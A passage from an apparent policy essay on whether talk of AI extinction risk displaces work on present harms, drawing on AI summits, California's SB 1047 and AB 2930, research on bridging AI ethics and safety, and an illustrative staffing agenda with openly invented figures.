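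The quiet period between the two waves of alarm is another rough test. If talk of extinction had been holding back work on present harms, that work should have done better once the talk died down. Instead, the US government revoked Biden's executive order, which had also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, and the EU delayed its rules on hiring software. A new president, late technical standards and fear of losing a race to rivals contributed a lot to these setbacks, so they don't refute the hypothesis, but they suggest that talk of extinction wasn't the main obstacle.

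### Summits and laws

A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so displacement should be visible in its programme. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The declaration mentioned bias and privacy but concentrated on the most capable models and possible catastrophic harm, as Kurbalija complained at the time.

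The British organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or mass automation, which they thought other international bodies and national governments could handle better. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* compares this to a climate summit that discusses global warming and leaves air pollution to others. The comparison is fair up to a point, but biased software also crosses borders when a company sells it in fifty countries. A better defence is that the meeting, though it took up diplomats' time, did not replace one on present harms, since nobody had planned a summit on bias for that week.

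The emphasis didn't last either. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which put digital divides, concentrated markets, work and energy use ahead of catastrophe. Britain and the United States declined to sign, and the British government said the statement did not adequately address national security. At the New Delhi summit of February 2026, one of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The others covered subjects such as skills, social inclusion, science and access to computing power. Near-term and mid-term issues took up most of both programmes, so any displacement at these summits was of distant issues by nearer ones.

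The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, shifted the focus back towards advanced AI. *The Next Web* reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. Incident alerts could help with present harms as well as distant risks, since agents that break into websites are already a problem. The four meetings in three years had different emphases, which seem to have depended mostly on the host and the recent news.

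Legislation is a better measure than summit programmes because laws bind people. Hung and colleagues' review of American federal documents and Iluobe and Selvan's review of African policies both gave little evidence that distant risks had become the main focus.

The EU looks like the best candidate for displacement. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. The EU's rules for the most capable models then applied on schedule, while those for CV-sorting software were delayed. Officials blamed the delay on late standards, whereas the rules for the most capable models could start with a code of practice instead. The dates fit the idea that the Commission put the distant risk first, but they don't prove it. Showing displacement would require evidence that officials or experts left the hiring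 standards to work on the code.

### The dispute over California's SB 1047

Bareis and colleagues report critics' more specific charge that bills like California's SB 1047 steered American debate towards speculative threats. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety tests of the largest models and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction, helped to draft it. In one official description, the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

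Alex Hanna, DAIR's head of research, thought SB 1047 showed lawmakers focusing too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Hanna would have preferred them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. Hanna could also cite AB 2930, a bill from the same 2024 session that would have made discriminatory AI illegal in housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a fine of $25,000 for each violation. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it.

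It is hard to find a point at which either bill hurt the other's chances, though they look like rivals. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against AB 2930, the discrimination bill, as did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including the drug maker Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. The companies from other industries had no stake in SB 1047 and would presumably have fought AB 2930 just as hard without it. Samantha Gordon, whose organisation TechEquity had lobbied for AB 2930, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress, which suggests she did not see it as a competitor.

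In the same session as SB 1047, the California legislature passed several narrower bills on present harms, covering deepfakes in elections, AI-generated child pornography, tools for detecting AI-made images, and government agencies' own use of generative AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a number of these bills but vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, quotes the governor's objection that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Mowshowitz replied that the bill concerned only whether a model was safe to release and restricted no particular use of it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about whether to regulate the model or what people do with it. If the legislature's attention was scarce, SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks, used up much of it without becoming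 law.

The critics' claim about coverage is better supported. Hanna said that SB 1047 "got the most noise", and KQED described the bills that succeeded as significantly less publicised. But publicity isn't always an advantage, since a little-publicised bill on labelling deepfakes may pass because few lobbyists notice it.

The opposition to SB 1047 is also some evidence against the charge that warnings of extinction serve AI companies. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that no other AI bill that year attracted more disdain from large technology firms and investors, and that Meta told lawmakers the bill would deter innovation. If talk of catastrophe protected these companies from regulation, they would have had no reason to fear the main bill it produced. But they may like what the talk does for their share price and dislike the laws that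 follow from it, so their opposition doesn't rule out Marcus's version of the charge.

Companies can also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention, and the Noema article's four authors include a vice president at Google. Both companies lobbied against the catastrophe bill and the discrimination bill, so their use of either argument doesn't reliably show which rules they would accept.

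Not everyone stayed in their camp, either. Marcus backed SB 1047 in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, even after late amendments had weakened it. Two years later, he blamed warnings of doom for enriching the AI companies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* covered SB 1047's successor, SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener wrote to avoid frightening the industry's supporters. Newsom signed that bill in September 2025.

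### Looking for displacement in one's own agenda

An agency is better placed than any of these researchers to check for displacement, because it knows how it used its own staff and money. Its main difficulty is deciding what to count.

Suppose an agency has 20 staff, ten of them on lending, and puts five people on the control of advanced AI. If a new grant pays for all five, lending's share of staff falls from 50 to 40 percent, but nobody has left lending work. If three of the five are new and two come from the lending team, the displacement is two people. Suppose instead that the agency asked the finance ministry for five more lending posts and got five for advanced AI. The lending team stays the same size but loses the growth it would have had, and only the budget correspondence would show this. An agency that reports only shares will find displacement in all three cases, while one that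 reports only headcounts will find it just in the second.

For each issue, the agency should record staff-days, money and committee time, starting before the new work begins. It should also record where each person on the new work came from and what they did there. Senior people's time should be recorded separately, because headcount doesn't show how they divide it. Five new recruits may take nothing from the lending team, but the team loses out if a director who used to read every lending case now spends two days a week on advanced AI.

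Whether the loss matters depends on how it affected the work. If the time taken to resolve a lending complaint rises from four months to seven just after the transfer, that suggests the transfer did harm. The agency should then rule out other causes, such as a jump in complaints or a hiring freeze. It could also compare its waiting times with those of a similar agency that did not take on advanced AI. If those rose by three months as well, the transfer probably wasn't the cause.

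The same records would also show when present harms displace work on distant risks. After a deepfake scandal, for example, a minister may pull the engineers off chip verification for six months. Few people complain when that happens, so the agency has to look for missed milestones, such as a prototype due in March that still isn't ready in September.

Finding displacement doesn't show that the transfer was a mistake. Grunewald came to think that arguing about distraction was a poor substitute for arguing about how large the risks are. If the chance of catastrophe is negligible, the agency shouldn't have moved even two people from lending, but if it is anywhere near the MIT panel's estimates, moving them might be an excellent decision. In that case, the agency should be able to explain the decision to the applicants who are waiting longer.

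## Drawing up an agenda that covers several horizons at once

An agency can work on advanced AI without taking staff off lending if some of its work serves both. For example, a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents could cover both a hiring tool that rejected women and an AI agent that broke into another company's computers. Several researchers have argued that AI governance should look for measures like this, and that the near-term and long-term camps should spend less effort arguing over which issues matter more.

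### Regrouping around benefit to society

Baum argued in 2018 that a division within both the presentist and futurist camps matters more than the one between them. In each camp, Baum distinguished "societalists", who care what AI does to society, from "intellectualists", who mainly want to build more intelligent machines for their own sake. Baum wanted societalists from both camps to join forces. Someone studying biased sentencing software and someone studying superintelligence would then work together to persuade colleagues who think the effects of AI are somebody else's job.

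Baum suggested that people focused on near-term AI and people focused on long-term AI cooperate on social norms, technical research and policy. Norms come first because they last and increase the number of researchers willing to work on the other two. An engineer who learns to check hiring software for bias may keep the habit when working on far more capable systems. For technical research, Baum's example was a 2016 list of safety problems whose lead author, Dario Amodei, considered them relevant to both near-term and long-term AI. In policy, near-term rules give lawyers and officials a reason to learn how AI works, and create government jobs for people who already understand it.

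Baum also endorsed writing laws in general terms so that they still apply when technology changes, and cited the proposed wording "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Courts could do little with that wording. The ban on unfair and deceptive practices is also general, but decades of Federal Trade Commission cases show companies what it means.

The proposal depends on a hopeful prediction that people who start with near-term harms will, on reflection, also come to care about future generations. Baum offered no data for this. The quarrels of 2023 suggest that shared concern for society isn't enough, because many critics of the extinction warnings doubted that the people issuing them cared about society.

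### The middle band as common ground

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum looked for common ground between presentists and futurists in the "medium-term AI hypothesis", which is that a period between the near and long terms matters to both. Autonomous weapons are a good example. Baum wrote in 2020 that existing AI could not adequately tell enemy fighters from civilians, but that medium-term AI might. Presentists who worry about war would want to follow that change, and futurists would worry that an arms race could speed up work on much more advanced AI.

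But the middle band might interest nobody. Baum calls this a "dead zone", in which AI is too uncertain for presentists and not powerful enough for futurists. A dead zone is more likely if the middle band is long. If AGI were 500 years away, few people in either camp would care about AI in 2250. The hypothesis that the middle band interests both camps is more plausible if today's techniques and institutions persist until AGI arrives.

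Baum examined four areas and found mixed support:

- Governance institutions gave strong support, because they last. The UN Security Council still has the permanent members it had in 1945.
- Cooperation between AI projects was unclear. Treaties are hard to agree, chip makers gain little from enforcing cooperation, and voluntary groups were too new to judge.
- Corporate development depended on whether research towards AGI would also make money in the short term.
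- Militaries gave some support, since they plan decades ahead and had already commissioned work on AGI.

The corporate condition now seems to hold, because leading developers sell the same kind of models that they use to speed up their own research. However, Baum inferred presentists' and futurists' interest in the medium term from what each camp says it values, and did not ask any of them. Anyone who expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 will also expect the medium term to be short, and may see no point in planning for it.

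*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* points out that planning for the middle band needs both deep technical expertise and a wide range of participants, and that existing methods tend to favour one over the other. A panel of engineers may know what software will be able to do in 2035 but not how a hospital would use it, while a citizens' assembly may have the opposite problem.

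Near-term and long-term work can inform each other even if no one is interested in the medium term. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that long-termists should follow near-term work because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on present harms could, in turn, use long-termists' forecasts and contingency plans. For instance, an electoral commission that now deals with faked audio could use scenarios about persuasive AI agents to prepare for the election after next.

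### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes a way for the two camps to cooperate without either changing its mind. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement won't be settled soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example.

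Stix and Maas suggest four areas for such agreements: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting citizens from opaque systems that shape their behaviour. A presentist and a futurist could both vote for a clause limiting these opaque systems, though the presentist might want it because companies exploit their users, while the futurist might fear that a government could one day use such systems to fix its own values in place forever.

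Stix and Maas support the case for unity with two historical examples. In the 2000s, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned their field into a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete shared goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. These cases are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate their point, and superpower politics also contributed a lot to the treaty.

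Rules for the most capable models look like a promising fifth area. Even AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), writes that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance".

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement has drawbacks. It can break down without warning because nobody has worked out its limits. Suppose both camps support mandatory tests before a developer releases a model for anyone to download. One camp may want open release so that outsiders can look for bias, while the other may want to keep the model from criminals. They will agree about the tests until a model does badly on them. An early agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led both camps to a better policy.

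Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that the camps debate within ordinary risk management instead. They place each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, extinction from runaway AI is unlikely but very high in impact, while bias is extremely likely but lower in impact overall. They argue that effort should be proportionate to each risk and that the responses should fit together. An organisation can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it.

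They compare this to a chemical company that faces spills now and the end of its carbon-intensive business later. Competent managers would plan for both. The method also lets a presentist disagree respectably, by arguing that governments should acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now.

Some critics won't accept these terms. Sætra and Danaher quote Emily Bender, who said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Others think measuring risks is itself political, so even filling in the grid together would concede too much. The grid also leaves out lead time, so two risks in the same square look equally pressing even if one needs a year of work and the other needs eight.

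### How far ethics and safety research overlap

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how much AI ethics research and AI safety research already overlap. The two fields only roughly match the near-term and long-term camps, since a lot of safety research concerns faults in current systems.

The study covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything from the two main ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection, extended with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One author labelled every paper with the risks and remedies it addressed, using titles and abstracts. A language model then scored the full texts from 1 to 4 on how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields'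 ideas.

| Kind of paper | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Scores low on both measures | 95.4% of papers |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Combines ideas without discussing the tensions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the tensions and combines ideas | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Engages mainly to reject the other field's framing | 32 |

The 95.4 percent figure is less worrying than it sounds, because it shows that most papers are specialised, which is normal in research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions, but their scores can't detect refusal. A paper on a better fairness test for credit scoring would count as disengaged because it doesn't mention superintelligence, which is irrelevant to its topic.

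The scoring is also approximate. At first, the researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure partly reflects the model's influence on them. They checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers that the model had classified as disengaged.

The overlap in subject matter is more useful for an agenda. Both fields study:

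- how to explain what a system is doing;
- whether benchmarks measure what they claim to;
- what happens when conditions differ from the training data;
- malicious use and weak governance;
- how to learn people's values and build them into a system.

People working on the same subject may want different measures. Ethics papers treat governance mainly as a way to assign liability, and safety papers treat it mainly as a way to make systems reliable. A regulator that promised "more transparency" might satisfy neither group. A rejected job applicant wants to know the reason for the decision and how to challenge it, while a safety researcher wants to examine the model's internal workings.

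### What shared measures leave out

The main objection to joint work is that it favours whatever is easiest to agree on. Stix and Maas warn that a careless agreement may rest on a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They call this the worst of both worlds, because it discourages open argument and produces no policy. They propose agreeing only on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with specified tests.

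Even a specific shared measure may miss the hardest problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only ethics papers dealt much with people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and only safety papers dealt much with AI agents that collude or models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Incident reports would help a little with all of these, but they wouldn't give an applicant a right of appeal or show how to control a superintelligence. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness against attack, though about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

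Safeguards can also work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. An agency that required these methods without testing for bias could reduce one harm while increasing the other.

Shared measures deserve an early place on an agenda because they are good value. But funding nothing else would neglect what each camp cares about most, so an agency should also keep some money for work that only one camp wants.

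### Triggers

An agency can put off part of the work on an issue by agreeing on a trigger, an observable event that sets off a measure decided beforehand. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, ties safety policy to what AI has been shown to do and economic policy to effects that officials can observe. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so evaluators need access before release, whereas a model that could replace accountants does them no harm until firms use it that way.

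RAND suggests that planners should rethink long timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first, but the second is much harder to observe because the AI companies have the best data.

The RAND report advises against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute what crossing them means, and the right response depends on circumstances. The warning is fair, but a trigger with no consequences is easy to ignore. A reasonable compromise is to require a named official to decide on a response within, say, 30 days of a system crossing the threshold, with a modest default measure taking effect if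 the official doesn't.

A trigger is useful only if the remaining work can be finished in the time the warning gives. For example, a government has to build a retraining system in advance and leave only the decision to expand it for later. The RAND paper adds that very fast automation could overwhelm retraining altogether, because there might be too few new jobs to train people for.

Preparing too much also has drawbacks. The RAND report lists the burden of compliance, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody starts, which is impossible to count. It recommends prioritizing preparations that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the ability to test models, but concedes that many of them wouldn't be ready in time under the shortest timelines.

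### An illustrative agenda with six issues

Suppose an agency with ten posts draws up its agenda in January 2027. All the figures here are invented. The agency sorts issues by the date by which each has a 50 percent chance of arriving. An issue is near-term if that date is within five years, mid-term if it is five to ten years away, and long-term if it is later. Each issue's start-by date is the date by which it has a 10 percent chance of arriving, minus the lead time. All dates refer to 1 January.

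| Issue and measure | Band | Arrival (10%, 50%, 90%) | Severity, 1 to 5 | Lead time | Start-by date | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software: enforcement | Near | Already here | 3 | 1 year | 2026 | 3 |
| Election deepfakes: rapid-response unit | Near | Already here | 3 | 1 year | 2026 | 2 |
| Copyright in AI-made pictures: new law | Near | Already here | 1 | 2 years | 2025 | 3 |
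| Mass loss of office jobs: retraining and benefits law | Mid | 2030, 2034, 2050 | 4 | 3 years | 2027 | 2 |
| Doctors losing skills to software: training rules | Mid | 2032, 2035, 2042 | 2 | 2 years | 2030 | 2 |
| Lasting loss of control: chip verification | Long | 2030, 2038, 2060 | 5 | 5 years | 2025 | 3 |

The measures need 15 posts, so at least one of them has to wait. The hiring and deepfake teams are permanent because new cases keep coming. The other teams finish when the lead time ends, and the agency can then fill their posts with people who have different skills.

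A strict near-term-first agency fills its posts in order of time horizon. It assigns eight posts to the three near-term issues and the last two to office jobs, a mid-term issue. When the copyright team finishes in 2029, the agency gives doctors' skills, the other mid-term issue, two of the three posts it needs. Work on loss of control can't start until the office jobs team finishes in 2030.

The alternative is to sort by start-by date and severity. An issue is due if its start-by date has passed or is no more than a year away, and the agency funds the due issues in order of severity, starting with the most severe. In 2027 every issue is due except doctors' skills. The agency assigns all ten posts to loss of control, office jobs, deepfakes and hiring, which leaves none for copyright until later.

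| Issue | Start, near-term first | Start, by start-by date and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | 2027 | 2027 |
| Election deepfakes | 2027 | 2027 |
| Copyright | 2027 | 2032 |
| Office jobs | 2027 | 2027 |
| Doctors' skills | 2029 | 2030 |
| Loss of control | 2030 | 2027 |

Three of the six issues start on the same day in either order, and work on doctors' skills moves by only a year. The main choice is whether copyright or loss of control gets three posts in 2027. If near-term issues go first, verification is ready in 2035. Assuming the chance that people have lost control rises steadily between the dates when it reaches 10 and 50 percent, it will be 35 percent by then. Starting on loss of control in 2027 would make verification ready in 2032, when the chance is 20 percent, but artists would wait an extra five years for a copyright law.

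Much of the gap arises because the teams are permanent. If the hiring and deepfake teams could finish in a year and disband, even the near-term-first agency would start on verification in 2028. But near-term work rarely runs out, so "near-term first" can become "near-term only" without anyone deciding it should.

The example makes near-term-first look worse than it might, because copyright is a mild issue. If the third near-term issue were instead attacks on the power grid, with a severity of 4 and the same staffing and lead time, the grid would get its three posts at once and hiring software would wait until 2029. Anyone persuaded by the argument from justice would object, and could reserve three posts for work on harms AI is already causing people before ranking the rest.

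If new evidence moves the 10 percent date for loss of control from 2030 to 2040, its start-by date becomes 2035. Loss of control is then no longer due, so copyright gets the three posts, and the two methods give the same order until 2030. Moving the 10 percent date only as far as 2033 would make no difference, because with a five-year lead time loss of control would still be due in 2027. The agency can therefore act before forecasters agree on whether the date is 2030 or 2033.

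Moving the 10 percent date earlier, to 2028, wouldn't change the order either, since posts are already assigned to loss of control, but it might change which measure those staff work on. Verification that won't be ready until 2032 would look much less useful, and the agency might move one of the three people to something cruder and quicker, such as inspecting cloud companies' billing records.

The example ranks issues by severity and leaves out how much each measure would achieve. An agency unsure whether verification would work could fund one engineer to build a prototype before committing all three posts. The severity scores could come from a panel like the one in MIT's Delphi study.

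### Faults to look for in an agenda

A reviewer could start by adding up the staff. If the measures need more people than the agency has and nothing on the list is waiting, the agency hasn't set priorities. It may also have counted the same people twice, for instance by listing a shared incident-reporting team under both lending and advanced AI. Other faults take longer to find:

- **A start-by date that rests on the 50 percent date, for a harm nobody could undo.** In the example, this would move the date for loss of control from 2025 to 2033, and the agency would think it had six years to spare.
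- **A lead time that covers only part of the work.** Passing a law may take two years, but writing standards and hiring inspectors can take several more.
- **A shared measure that nobody could fail to carry out.** If the reviewer can't describe what breaking the rule would look like, it is probably only a principle.
- **A trigger that nobody watches.** Each one needs a named person, a source of data the agency can actually get, and enough time to respond after it goes off.
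- **Severity scores from the teams that want the posts.** People who work on an issue tend to think it is serious, so someone else should check their scores.
- **An issue that waits without a review date.** Copyright waits five years in the example, and somebody should check before 2032 whether it is still a mild problem.
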